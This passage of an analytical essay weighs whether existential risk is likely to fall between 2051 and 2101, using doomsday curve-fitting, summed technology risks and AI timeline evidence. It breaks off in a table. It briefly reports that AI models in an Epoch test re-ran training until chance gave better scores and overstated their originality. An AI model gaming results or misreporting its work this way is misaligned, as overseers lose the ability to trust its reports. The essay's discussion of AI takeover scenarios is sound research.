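Setting p to one half gives Laplace's rule again. Suppose p is 1 in 300 and the count begins in 1956, when AI research became a field. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the next year is 1 in 370, or 0.27%, compared with 1.4% under Laplace's rule. Under this model, the chance that AGI arrives is about 6% before 2051 and 11% from 2051 to 2101.

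Davidson also counted researcher-years and computing power as trials, which raises the estimated chance of success when investment grows quickly. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the framework useless because research has no clear "first trial". The reply was that the result depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the reference classes used to set it. That is true, but choosing those inputs still requires subjective judgement.

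Davidson's model deliberately leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do, so its forecast is a starting point, and the evidence since 2021 justifies a large revision. Ord contrasts two views from 2025. Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both dates come before the window opens. The model also estimates when a technology will arrive, so a forecaster would still need to estimate whether and when a catastrophe would follow.

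### The doomsday equation of 1960

Trend lines seem more useful than elapsed time because some of them lead to a specific year. The most famous example is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, explains that the human population would approach infinity on the date in the paper's title if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

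Under exponential growth, a population takes the same time to double however large it is. Crowding usually slows growth down, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at keeping its members alive. The growth rate per person then rises with the number of people. With N for the population, and a and k as constants:

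> growth in N per year = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, t₀:

> N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and found the values of t₀, K and k that fitted them best. K was about 179 billion, and k was 0.990, with an error of 0.009. The critical date t₀ was 2026.87, with a stated error of 5.5 years. The curve typically differed from the data by only about 7%.

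The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, and that anyone who read the paper's equations could see the margin of error of five and a half years.

Since k is almost 1, the doubling time at any moment is about half the time left until t₀. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the resulting doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

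The equation did well for decades. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a 1975 *Science* article, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the equation in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says population began to fall short of the equation in about 1993, while *End of the world in 2026?* puts the start of the shortfall at around 2000. The error then grew very quickly. The equation gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when the actual population was about 6.1 billion, and 10.9 billion for 2010, when it was about 7 billion. For the start of 2026 the equation gives more than 200 billion, compared with an actual population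 of a little over 8 billion.

The mechanism had failed long before the error appeared in the totals. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, shortly after the paper appeared. The equation implied only about 1.6% at that time, so the real population rose above the predicted curve, and this lead hid the slowdown for a quarter of a century. By 1993 the equation required growth of 2.9% a year, but actual growth was about 1.5%. A forecaster who checked only the totals would have become more confident while the forecast was failing.

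Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to the dangers of accelerating growth. He did not expect the population to become infinite. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady, and estimated that this would require roughly halving the birth rate. According to Mapping Ignorance, the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Cohen's complaint that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children" is a fair criticism of the equation, but the paper's last page is mostly about that possibility. Friday 13 November 2026 was an ordinary day, and many governments were worried about having too few births.

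### What a critical date measures

The stated error of 5.5 years measures how precisely the data determine t₀ if the equation remains true. It leaves out the chance that the equation stops being true, which was the only source of error that mattered. The paper also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These shrinking errors all assume the same equation, so they don't show that the forecast was getting closer to the truth.

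The date was also less certain than the error suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve with doomsday around 2100 and k at 1.17 also fits reasonably well, at least by eye. A forecaster looking for support for a window of 2051 to 2101 could have used that curve.

Run backwards, the equation puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his colleagues noticed this and sensibly replied that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. The same reply applies to the future, because an infinite population is just as impossible. Growth had to stop following the curve by 2026 at the latest.

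A fitted curve of this kind therefore gives a date by which its own assumptions will have failed. Whether that failure is a disaster depends on what happens instead. Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion this year and its cost triples every year. In about eleven years it would cost more than the output of the world economy. We can be confident that the tripling will stop before then, but we can't tell from the curve whether it will stop because of a war, a shortage of chips, investors losing interest or something else.

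Extrapolating over size instead of time has the same weakness, and extrapolation can make a catastrophe look impossibly rare as easily as imminent. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extends the distribution of deaths from terrorist attacks to cover the whole human race, and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from an attack in the next 50 years. He advises against taking the number very seriously, because the largest attacks on record are so much smaller than one that would cause extinction.

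Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette repeated the exercise in 2001 with both world population and economic output, and arrived at a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. That is almost exactly when a 25-to-75-year window opens. They described the date as an abrupt transition to a new regime, and thought the transition had already begun because population growth had peaked around 1970. The visible part of the transition so far is that people are having smaller families. To use 2052 as evidence for the window, a forecaster would have to show that the new regime is an existential catastrophe.

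## Building the window from when dangerous technologies arrive

A forecaster who puts most of the risk between 2051 and 2101 needs some idea of what will cause the catastrophe and when that catastrophe will become possible. The usual method is to forecast when each dangerous technology will arrive, estimate how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and add up the results.

### The calculation

The forecaster starts with a spread of arrival dates for each technology. The arrival date is the year the technology becomes able to cause the catastrophe. The forecaster also needs the chance that an arrival in a given year leads to catastrophe, and the delay between arrival and the point of no return.

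Suppose a technology has a 4% chance of arriving in 2045. If it arrives then, there is a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe, and if it does, there is a 25% chance that the point of no return comes exactly ten years later. This path adds 0.04 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.2%, to the risk for 2055. The full risk for 2055 is the sum over every earlier arrival year and every technology. With A for the probability that technology i arrives in year u, q for the chance that this arrival leads to disaster, and d for the probability of a delay of t − u years:

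> risk in year t = Σᵢ Σᵤ Aᵢ(u) × qᵢ(u) × dᵢ(t − u)

As with yearly hazards, simple addition slightly overstates the total, and the same survival arithmetic corrects it.

Some dangers are already here, so they have no arrival date to forecast. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between step risks and state risks. A step risk spikes around a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. Ord calls these "transition risks", as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. The arrival formula suits step risks, and state risks go into the sum as a yearly hazard.

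AI may pose both kinds of risk. In a model by the economist Li Gan, running a dangerous AI system adds risk every month, and each advance to a stronger system adds risk of its own (Gan 2026, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). Slower development then adds months of the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the time to make the systems safer.

### Eight forecasts from 2020

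In September 2020, eight people posted forecasts of when an existential catastrophe might happen in a thread on LessWrong. On average, they gave a 19.3% chance of a catastrophe before 2120 and an 80.7% chance of one later or never. In the averaged forecast, 2040 was the most likely single year.

Most participants scaled down a forecast of when AI would arrive. One took their own distribution for AGI, multiplied it by 50%, and added a small constant rate for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. Another started from AGI dates, added a short delay for superintelligence to appear, and lowered the chance of disaster over time as people gained experience. A third expected AGI around 2030 and gave an 8% chance of catastrophe in the 2030s, 11% in the 2040s and only 6% for the rest of the century, because by then a superintelligence would be firmly in control and could deal with other threats.

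The peak in 2040 therefore mostly reflects when participants expected AI to arrive. It is also weaker evidence than eight independent forecasts would be. Michael Aird, whose forecast served as the thread's example, warned in *Forecasting thread existential risk* that he would give his own forecast very little weight. He had used quick methods and drawn on Ord's estimates and an earlier LessWrong thread about AI dates, which other participants could easily have read too.

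One participant had doubts about the shape of the forecast's curve, which made the 2030s seven times as likely as the 2090s. Anyone who starts out thinking the two decades equally likely needs evidence strong enough to shift the odds by a factor of seven, and this participant wasn't sure of having it. But the same argument would apply to the 2190s and the 2290s, and spreading the risk evenly over centuries soon leads to an unreasonable forecast too, a problem the participant left unsolved.

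Giving every decade equal probability is a poor starting point for an event with no final deadline. Gott's rule, applied in 2020 and counting from 1945, makes a catastrophe in the 2030s about 2.8 times as likely as one in the 2090s. Someone who accepts that baseline needs evidence worth only a further factor of 2.5 to reach a ratio of about 7 to 1. That further factor is still a claim about when AI will arrive, and it needs its own support.

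### Ord's and Kokotajlo's dates for AI

*Broad Timelines*, Ord's March 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, gives his own distribution for when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gave the same figures in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026.

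Ord argues for such a wide range because well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, disagree by decades. A narrow forecast implies that nearly everyone whose estimate falls outside it is wrong, and nobody is in a good position to know that. He adds that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

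Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI soon. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports that the most likely year was 2028, but the chance of such AI arriving by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard this would fairly conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive.

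Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates. In November, a group that includes him put a 35–65% chance on AI of this kind arriving before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster therefore has to adjust for possible slowdowns before using the dates in the formula. For example, if the chance of arrival before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival by then, the overall probability is 35%.

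Whether a median is 2028 or 2030 matters little for a window that opens in 2051, though. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), but every version put most of the probability well before the window. The window depends on the tail of the distribution. In the version Ord describes, between 10% and 24% of the probability falls after 2050, and some of that is for arrival after 2101 or never.

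Ord's tail is fatter. He gives only three points, so to find out how much of his distribution falls inside the window we have to draw a curve through them. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply the number of years, has roughly the right shape. One such curve can't fit all three points, because the median of 12 years is 4 times the lower limit and the upper limit is more than 8 times the median. We can join two halves of different widths at the median. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

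> chance of arrival within t years = Φ(ln(t/12) / s), where s is 1.08 up to year 12 and 1.65 after it

This gives a 67% chance of arrival before 2051, 19% from 2051 to 2101, and 13% later or never. The curve puts 21% on the first five years, which is close to Ord's separate estimate of about one in five. Joining his median and upper limit with a straight line on the same scale gives 64% before 2051 and 21% from 2051 to 2101, so the choice of curve matters little here.

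In Ord's distribution, about two-thirds of the arrival dates therefore fall before a 25-to-75-year window, and a fifth fall inside it. The breadth of the distribution is a good argument against a confident forecast of 2028, but it doesn't support forecasting a catastrophe after 2051.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, AI arrives according to the curve above and has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe as soon as it arrives. Other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, add a risk of 0.05% a year from the start of 2040. Existing dangers, such as nuclear war, add 0.02% a year throughout. The table gives the risk from each source in percentage points over the hundred years from the start of 2026.

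| Source | Before 2051 | 2051 to 2101 | 2101 to 2126 | Whole century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Other new technologies | 0.55 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 4.3 |
| Existing dangers | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| All sources | 7.8 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 15.3 |
| Share of the total | 51% | 36% | 14% | 100% |

The first AI figure is the 67% chance of arrival before 2051 multiplied by 10%. The 0.55 below it is eleven years of risk at 0.05% a year. Compounding the risks properly, instead of adding them, lowers the total to 14.6% and changes the shares to 53%, 35% and 13%.

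So a forecaster with these beliefs should expect any catastrophe this century to come before the 25-to-75-year window begins. Less of the century's risk falls within the window than the roughly 50% that would under a constant hazard.

10% may seem too high for AI. If the chance of disaster when AI arrives is 1% instead, the total risk falls to 7.2%, with 24% of that risk before the window, 51% inside it and 25% after it. The window's share rises by 15 points, but only to what it would be under a constant hazard.

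This is because the window's overall share is an average of its shares of three risks, weighted by the size of each risk. The window holds 22% of the century's AI risk, 50% of the risk from existing dangers and 58% of the risk from other new technologies. When AI risk is set at 10%, it makes up most of the total and pulls the average down. It makes up only an eighth of the total when set at 1%, and the rest is nearly a constant hazard. Changing the sizes of the three risks cannot raise the overall share above 58%, the highest of the three shares.

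The other inputs are also debatable. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* collects Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, which come to about 8% a century for new technologies other than AI and about 0.3% for existing dangers. The example's rate is lower than Ord's for new technologies and much higher for existing dangers. If we use rates close to his (0.1% a year from 2040 for new technologies and 0.003% a year throughout for existing dangers) and keep AI at 10%, the window holds 40% of the risk.

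To reach 80%, a forecaster has to change the estimated timing of at least one large risk. They might think a dangerous technology will probably arrive after 2051, or that the point of no return will come long after it arrives.

### How long the delay is

The example assumes no delay between AI's arrival and the point of no return, and this assumption affects the result more than any other input. If the delay is 20 years and everything else stays the same, only 21% of the risk falls before 2051, 64% falls within the window, and 15% comes later. With a ten-year delay, 42% falls within the window.

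Whether such a delay is plausible depends on which event the arrival forecast is for. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the times until five events: an AI system has some capability, it affects the physical world, the point of no return passes, AI is visibly in charge, and everyone is dead. A long gap between the capability and the point of no return would support a later window.

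One possible source of delay is an AI system's lack of experience. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that a superintelligent system fresh from training might resemble a brilliant new graduate, with enormous potential but no experience of running a company or handling a crisis. He thought it might need six months to 20 years in a role to reach a senior level, depending on the job.

Adding those 20 years to Ord's median of 2038 would be a mistake, because his definition of transformative AI already requires a system that could take over the world. He calls its arrival the "deadline for alignment". A forecaster could add the delay to an earlier milestone, such as the first AI to surpass people at mathematics and programming. But they would still have to argue that a misaligned AI would need decades of experience before people lost control of it, which is a much stronger claim than saying it would need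 decades to become a good chief executive.

The delay can also be negative. In Kokotajlo's examples, the outcome is settled before any AI can take over, which would shift risk from the window to earlier years.

### A changing chance of disaster

The example also assumes AI has the same 10% chance of causing disaster no matter when it arrives. Many people expect the chance to fall as researchers learn to make AI safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a rough estimate that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by one percentage point. The paper describes both numbers as very uncertain.

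On those assumptions, the chance of disaster is 46% if AI arrives in 2026, 21% if it arrives in 2051 and zero from 2072. Combined with Ord's arrival dates, this gives a total AI risk of 26%, with 95% of that risk falling before 2051. That share was 75% with a fixed chance of disaster. It rises because late arrivals, which were already a minority, now also carry the lowest chance of disaster.

The exact form of the decline hardly matters. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models safety work as reducing the danger by a fixed proportion each year, so the danger never quite reaches zero. At an invented rate of 5% a year, 94% of the century's AI risk still falls before 2051. Optimism about safety research is a reason to expect less total risk, but it also makes a window of 2051 to 2101 harder to defend.

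A later arrival might instead be more dangerous. If computer chips become cheap and plentiful before anyone knows how to build superintelligence, many small groups, including some with no safety staff, might be able to build it once somebody finds out how. But even if the chance of disaster is 20% rather than 10% for any arrival after the start of 2051, the window's share in the worked example rises only from 36% to 42%.

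Preparation can greatly change the total risk without changing the dates much on a scale of decades. In Gan's scenario, AI development at full speed takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time, a figure he takes from an AI Futures Project example. If the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same path no more than a year late, the risk can fall to 8%. This holds only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

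### When one risk changes another

Adding up the risks from each technology separately assumes that what happens with one doesn't affect the others. This is hard to believe for AI, because a superintelligence that shared human goals might be able to prevent engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Those hazards would then last only until it arrived.

To include this in the worked example, we multiply each year's other hazards by the chance that AI hasn't yet arrived. The total risk falls from 15.3% to 10.4%, and the window's share of it falls from 36% to 26%, with 69% now coming before 2051. The window's share falls because its risk came mostly from slow, steady dangers, which AI removes before 2051 in many possible futures. If AI's chance of disaster is set at 1%, the window's share falls from 51% to 39%.

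AI could also make other dangerous technologies arrive sooner. Suppose a dangerous biological technology would arrive in 2060 at the present rate of progress, but transformative AI arrives in 2038 and doubles that rate. The remaining 22 years of work would then take 11, so the technology would arrive in 2049, two years before the window opens.

Other links between risks affect the total probability of catastrophe. A war between great powers might leave humanity's potential intact but still make an AI catastrophe more likely by ending cooperation on safety. A forecaster who already includes this risk in the estimate for AI shouldn't count it again under war.

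Risks can also share a cause. If AI and engineered pathogens each have a 10% chance of destroying humanity's potential, the total risk is 19% when the two are independent. The total is 10% when both depend entirely on whether governments are competent, because they then go wrong in exactly the same possible futures. The date then depends on which arrives first, so such overlap tends to make the window earlier as well as reduce the total.

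## Justifying the earliest date

In the worked example, about half of the century's risk falls before 2051. A forecaster who wants the window to open in 2051 has to argue that nothing is likely to destroy humanity's potential in the next 25 years. That claim is hard to defend because it covers nuclear war, engineered pathogens, AI and anything else someone might invent by then.

### The fastest route sets the date

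The first catastrophe comes by whichever route is fastest, so showing that one technology is decades away does little to justify the earliest date. Suppose there are five independent routes, and for each one a forecaster is 97% sure it will not cause a catastrophe before 2051. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.97^5, or 86%, leaving a 14% risk. If the forecaster then proves that one route is impossible before 2051, the risk falls only to 11%. To bring it below 5%, they need to be about 99% sure about every route. If the routes share causes, the total risk is lower, but it can never be lower than the risk from the most dangerous route alone.

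Nobody can defend a claim of zero risk before 2051. Several countries could use their nuclear arsenals tomorrow. Ord estimates the risk from existing dangers at about 0.3% a century, which is low but applies from today.

Evidence about present AI systems adds a little more support for the earliest date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This judgement covers one company's models on one date, and the models of 2030 or 2045 will be different.

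The defensible claim is therefore that the chance of a catastrophe before 2051 is less than x%. If the window is an 80% interval, x% is a tenth of the total risk. For a total risk of one in six over the next hundred years, that is 1.7%, or about 0.07% a year from all sources together.

### Missing steps and the atomic bomb

The most natural reason to start the window late is that a technology doesn't work yet. The forecaster lists the problems researchers still have to solve and judges that solving them will take more than 25 years. The history of nuclear weapons is a good test of this reasoning.

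In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the reactions known at the time, which consumed far more energy than they released. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that he read a report of the speech in London and began looking for an exception. He soon realized that if a neutron could make an atom release energy and two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. But Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way, and by the end of 1938 he had almost given up. In January 1939 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that neutrons could split uranium, and in July 1945 the United States tested a bomb.

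The atomic bomb came less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech and six and a half years after Hahn and Strassmann's paper. In 1933, an accurate list of the missing steps would have included finding the right element, achieving a chain reaction, producing the fuel and designing the weapon. A forecaster who concluded from that list that the bomb was at least 25 years away would have been wrong.

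Some arithmetic shows why one missing discovery gives so little protection. Suppose a technology needs a discovery that has a 5% chance of happening each year, followed by six years of engineering. It arrives within 25 years if the discovery comes in the first 19. With g for the yearly chance of discovery, L for the engineering time and T for the number of years:

> chance of arrival within T years = 1 − (1 − g)^(T − L)

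Suppose a dangerous technology depends on one missing discovery, which has a 5% chance of being made each year, and the technology would arrive six years after the discovery. The chance that it arrives within 25 years is then 62%. To get that down to 10%, the yearly chance of discovery has to be below about 0.55%, and nobody can estimate the odds of an unknown discovery that precisely. An earliest date of 25 years is much easier to justify if several discoveries are missing. If three have to be made one after another, each with a 5% chance a year once the previous one is made, the chance of arrival within 25 years is only about 7%.

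Fission is only one case, and it was unusually fast. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control nuclear fusion for energy within two decades, but there are still no fusion power stations. A forecaster who knew only that both technologies were physically possible could not have known that fission would take twelve years and fusion more than seventy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons and warned the US government about them in 1939, but he could not have foreseen that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares also recall a *New York Times* article from 1903, published about ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew, which suggested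 that a flying machine might take one to ten million years.

They conclude that not knowing when AI will become dangerous is different from knowing that it is a long way off. This is a good objection to treating uncertainty as a reason to start the window late, and an equally good objection to being certain that dangerous AI will arrive before 2051.

Some lower bounds can still be justified. In August 1939 Szilard could safely have said that nobody would test an atomic bomb within six months, because nobody had built a reactor or produced the fuel. A bound like this rests on work that takes a minimum amount of time, however much money is spent on it. It usually covers months or a few years.

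### Mirror bacteria

The clearest recent example of an earliest date based on missing technical steps concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might resist many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. According to JCVI, a genomics research institute, the group had 38 authors in nine countries and published a 300-page technical report alongside the warning. The group judged that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away because it would require large investments and major technical advances.

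Two of the authors later gave the range as 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health. That range runs from the end of 2034 to the end of 2054, counting from the warning. The lower bound is 16 years too early for a window that opens in 2051, even though this technology was chosen because so much of it has yet to be developed. If we spread the probability evenly over the range, 80% of it falls before 2051.

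If AI doubled the pace of the relevant biological research from the end of 2030, the range would become 2032 to 2042, entirely before the window.

These dates assume that somebody tries to develop the technology. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the authors, some of whom had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, don't believe any researchers are now pursuing mirror bacteria. They have continued to hold meetings on how to reduce the danger. If scientists' restraint has a 90% chance of lasting until 2051, and the technology would otherwise have an 80% chance of arriving by then, the chance of arrival falls to 8%. This is a much better bound than the technical one, but it relies on a forecast of human behaviour and covers only one route to catastrophe.

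### Factories, inputs, adoption and resilience

Industrial lead times are easier to estimate than the timing of discoveries. The wartime project to build the atomic bomb took about three years from 1942 and employed more than 100,000 people. A government acting urgently can evidently build an industry from almost nothing in much less than 25 years.

One bomb could not end civilisation, however. The United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. If nuclear weapons became an existential danger in about 1960, they did so 27 years after Rutherford's speech. Someone who predicted in 1933 that nuclear weapons would not be able to destroy humanity for at least 25 years would have been right, but mostly because countries needed 15 years to build the arsenals. A delay like that protects us only from technologies that people have to manufacture in large numbers. A pathogen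 multiplies on its own, and a developer can copy AI software quickly, although running many copies takes many computer chips.

Limits on inputs can also slow a technology down. Suppose dangerous AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of today's best systems. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI will reach that level in three years. For it to take 25 years, growth would have to fall to about 32% a year, starting now. If dangerous AI needs a million times today's level, growth would only have to fall to 74% a year. A forecaster therefore can't get a date from a shortage of chips or electricity without also knowing how much effective compute AI needs to become dangerous.

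The delay between a technology's invention and its wide use matters when a catastrophe depends on wide use. An AI takeover might require systems that already run much of the economy, in which case slow adoption by companies and governments would delay it. A pathogen, however, needs to be released only once. For most routes to catastrophe, a forecaster who relies on slow adoption therefore has to explain why a few early users could not cause the catastrophe themselves.

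The last kind of support is that eight billion people, spread over every continent and many remote islands, are hard to kill. This is a good reason to think that most disasters would fall short of extinction, but it lowers the total risk more than it changes the timing. If resilience halves the chance of catastrophe from every route in every year, the risk before 2051 in the worked example drops from 7.8% to 3.9%, but half of the century's risk still falls by then. Remote islands are also little help against a permanent world dictatorship or an AI that deliberately looks for survivors.

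### The evidence that AI will arrive early

AI is the strongest reason to doubt a 2051 start for the window, because several people who build it expect human-level systems within a few years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. In November 2026, Shane Legg, another co-founder, provisionally put the probability of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg. Legg has used that term for AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can.

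Neither of them was forecasting when AI could take over the world, so that could come later than the dates they gave. But even a 20-year delay after 2028 would end in 2048, before the window starts. They also have a commercial interest in optimism, although *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

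More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers interviewed employees and analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

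Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the pace of progress requires a far larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the growth and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

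Better algorithms depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' work has to speed up four to nine times for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate of the speed-up in work to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If faster progress keeps accelerating research, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

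METR's result surprised the AI Futures Project too. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather depend entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without any AI. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and a fuller model gives a median of February 2027.

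These forecasts undermine a 2051 bound even if they are inaccurate. If the work predicted to take about a year takes twenty, it will still end before 2048.

### The evidence that it will take longer

METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. AI could also make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them.

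Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of whether AI can replace human researchers. The research group Epoch AI gave two AI models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new training technique. It compared their results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

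Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated how original the work was. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still did not fully match it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

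These results are evidence against full automation at the end of 2026 and make a date in 2027 less plausible. They are very weak evidence about 2050. Owen and Bye describe progress as "exceptionally fast", and an earliest date of 2051 requires the remaining gap to last another 24 years.

Ord gives further reasons for expecting later dates. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that AI systems keep mastering new benchmarks, but nobody knows how many more layers of ability they need. There might be one or ten. Some of the past growth in computing power came from spending more money and redirecting existing chip production to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely. Human-written training data is also limited.

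He also pointed out that the largest recent gains came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check millions of attempts. Most skills can't be checked this way. To learn to run a profitable café by the same method, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. If growth in computing power doesn't produce extremely capable AI by the early or mid-2030s, he thinks such AI may require new conceptual breakthroughs, whose timing is very hard to predict.

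These are all good reasons to keep some probability on arrival after 2051, but even together they don't justify putting most of it there. Ord's own dates put about two-thirds of the probability earlier, and he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. That interview also came before METR published its assessment.

### Deliberate delay

A forecaster might instead expect people to slow AI down on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement so that work on preventing risks could keep up. One proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop more capable ones.

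Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up. In Lifland's model, postponing one large training run by six weeks causes a delay of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Moving Ord's median from 2038 to 2051 would require a 13-year delay.

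Only a long international moratorium could delay AI by that much. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, and that America's lead over China is too short to allow this without an agreement. Ord thinks a treaty between the two countries is possible. He also suggests a moratorium could become easier to maintain as people got used to it, but chips might accumulate in the meantime, and developers might advance rapidly as soon as it ended.

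A moratorium would support a late opening date better than any technical argument about AI, but the forecaster has to be very confident in it. Suppose AI able to take over the world has a 90% chance of arriving before 2051 at full speed. To reduce this to 10%, the forecaster has to be 89% sure that a moratorium will begin in time and hold until 2051. (Ord's dates already allow for some chance of a slowdown, so subtracting the effect of a moratorium from them would count it twice.)

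### How small x can be

The table multiplies the chance that AI able to take over the world arrives before 2051 by the chance that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Like the worked example, this calculation assumes that any catastrophe happens as soon as the AI arrives.

| Chance of arrival before 2051 | Risk if 1% of arrivals end in disaster | If 5% do | If 10% do |
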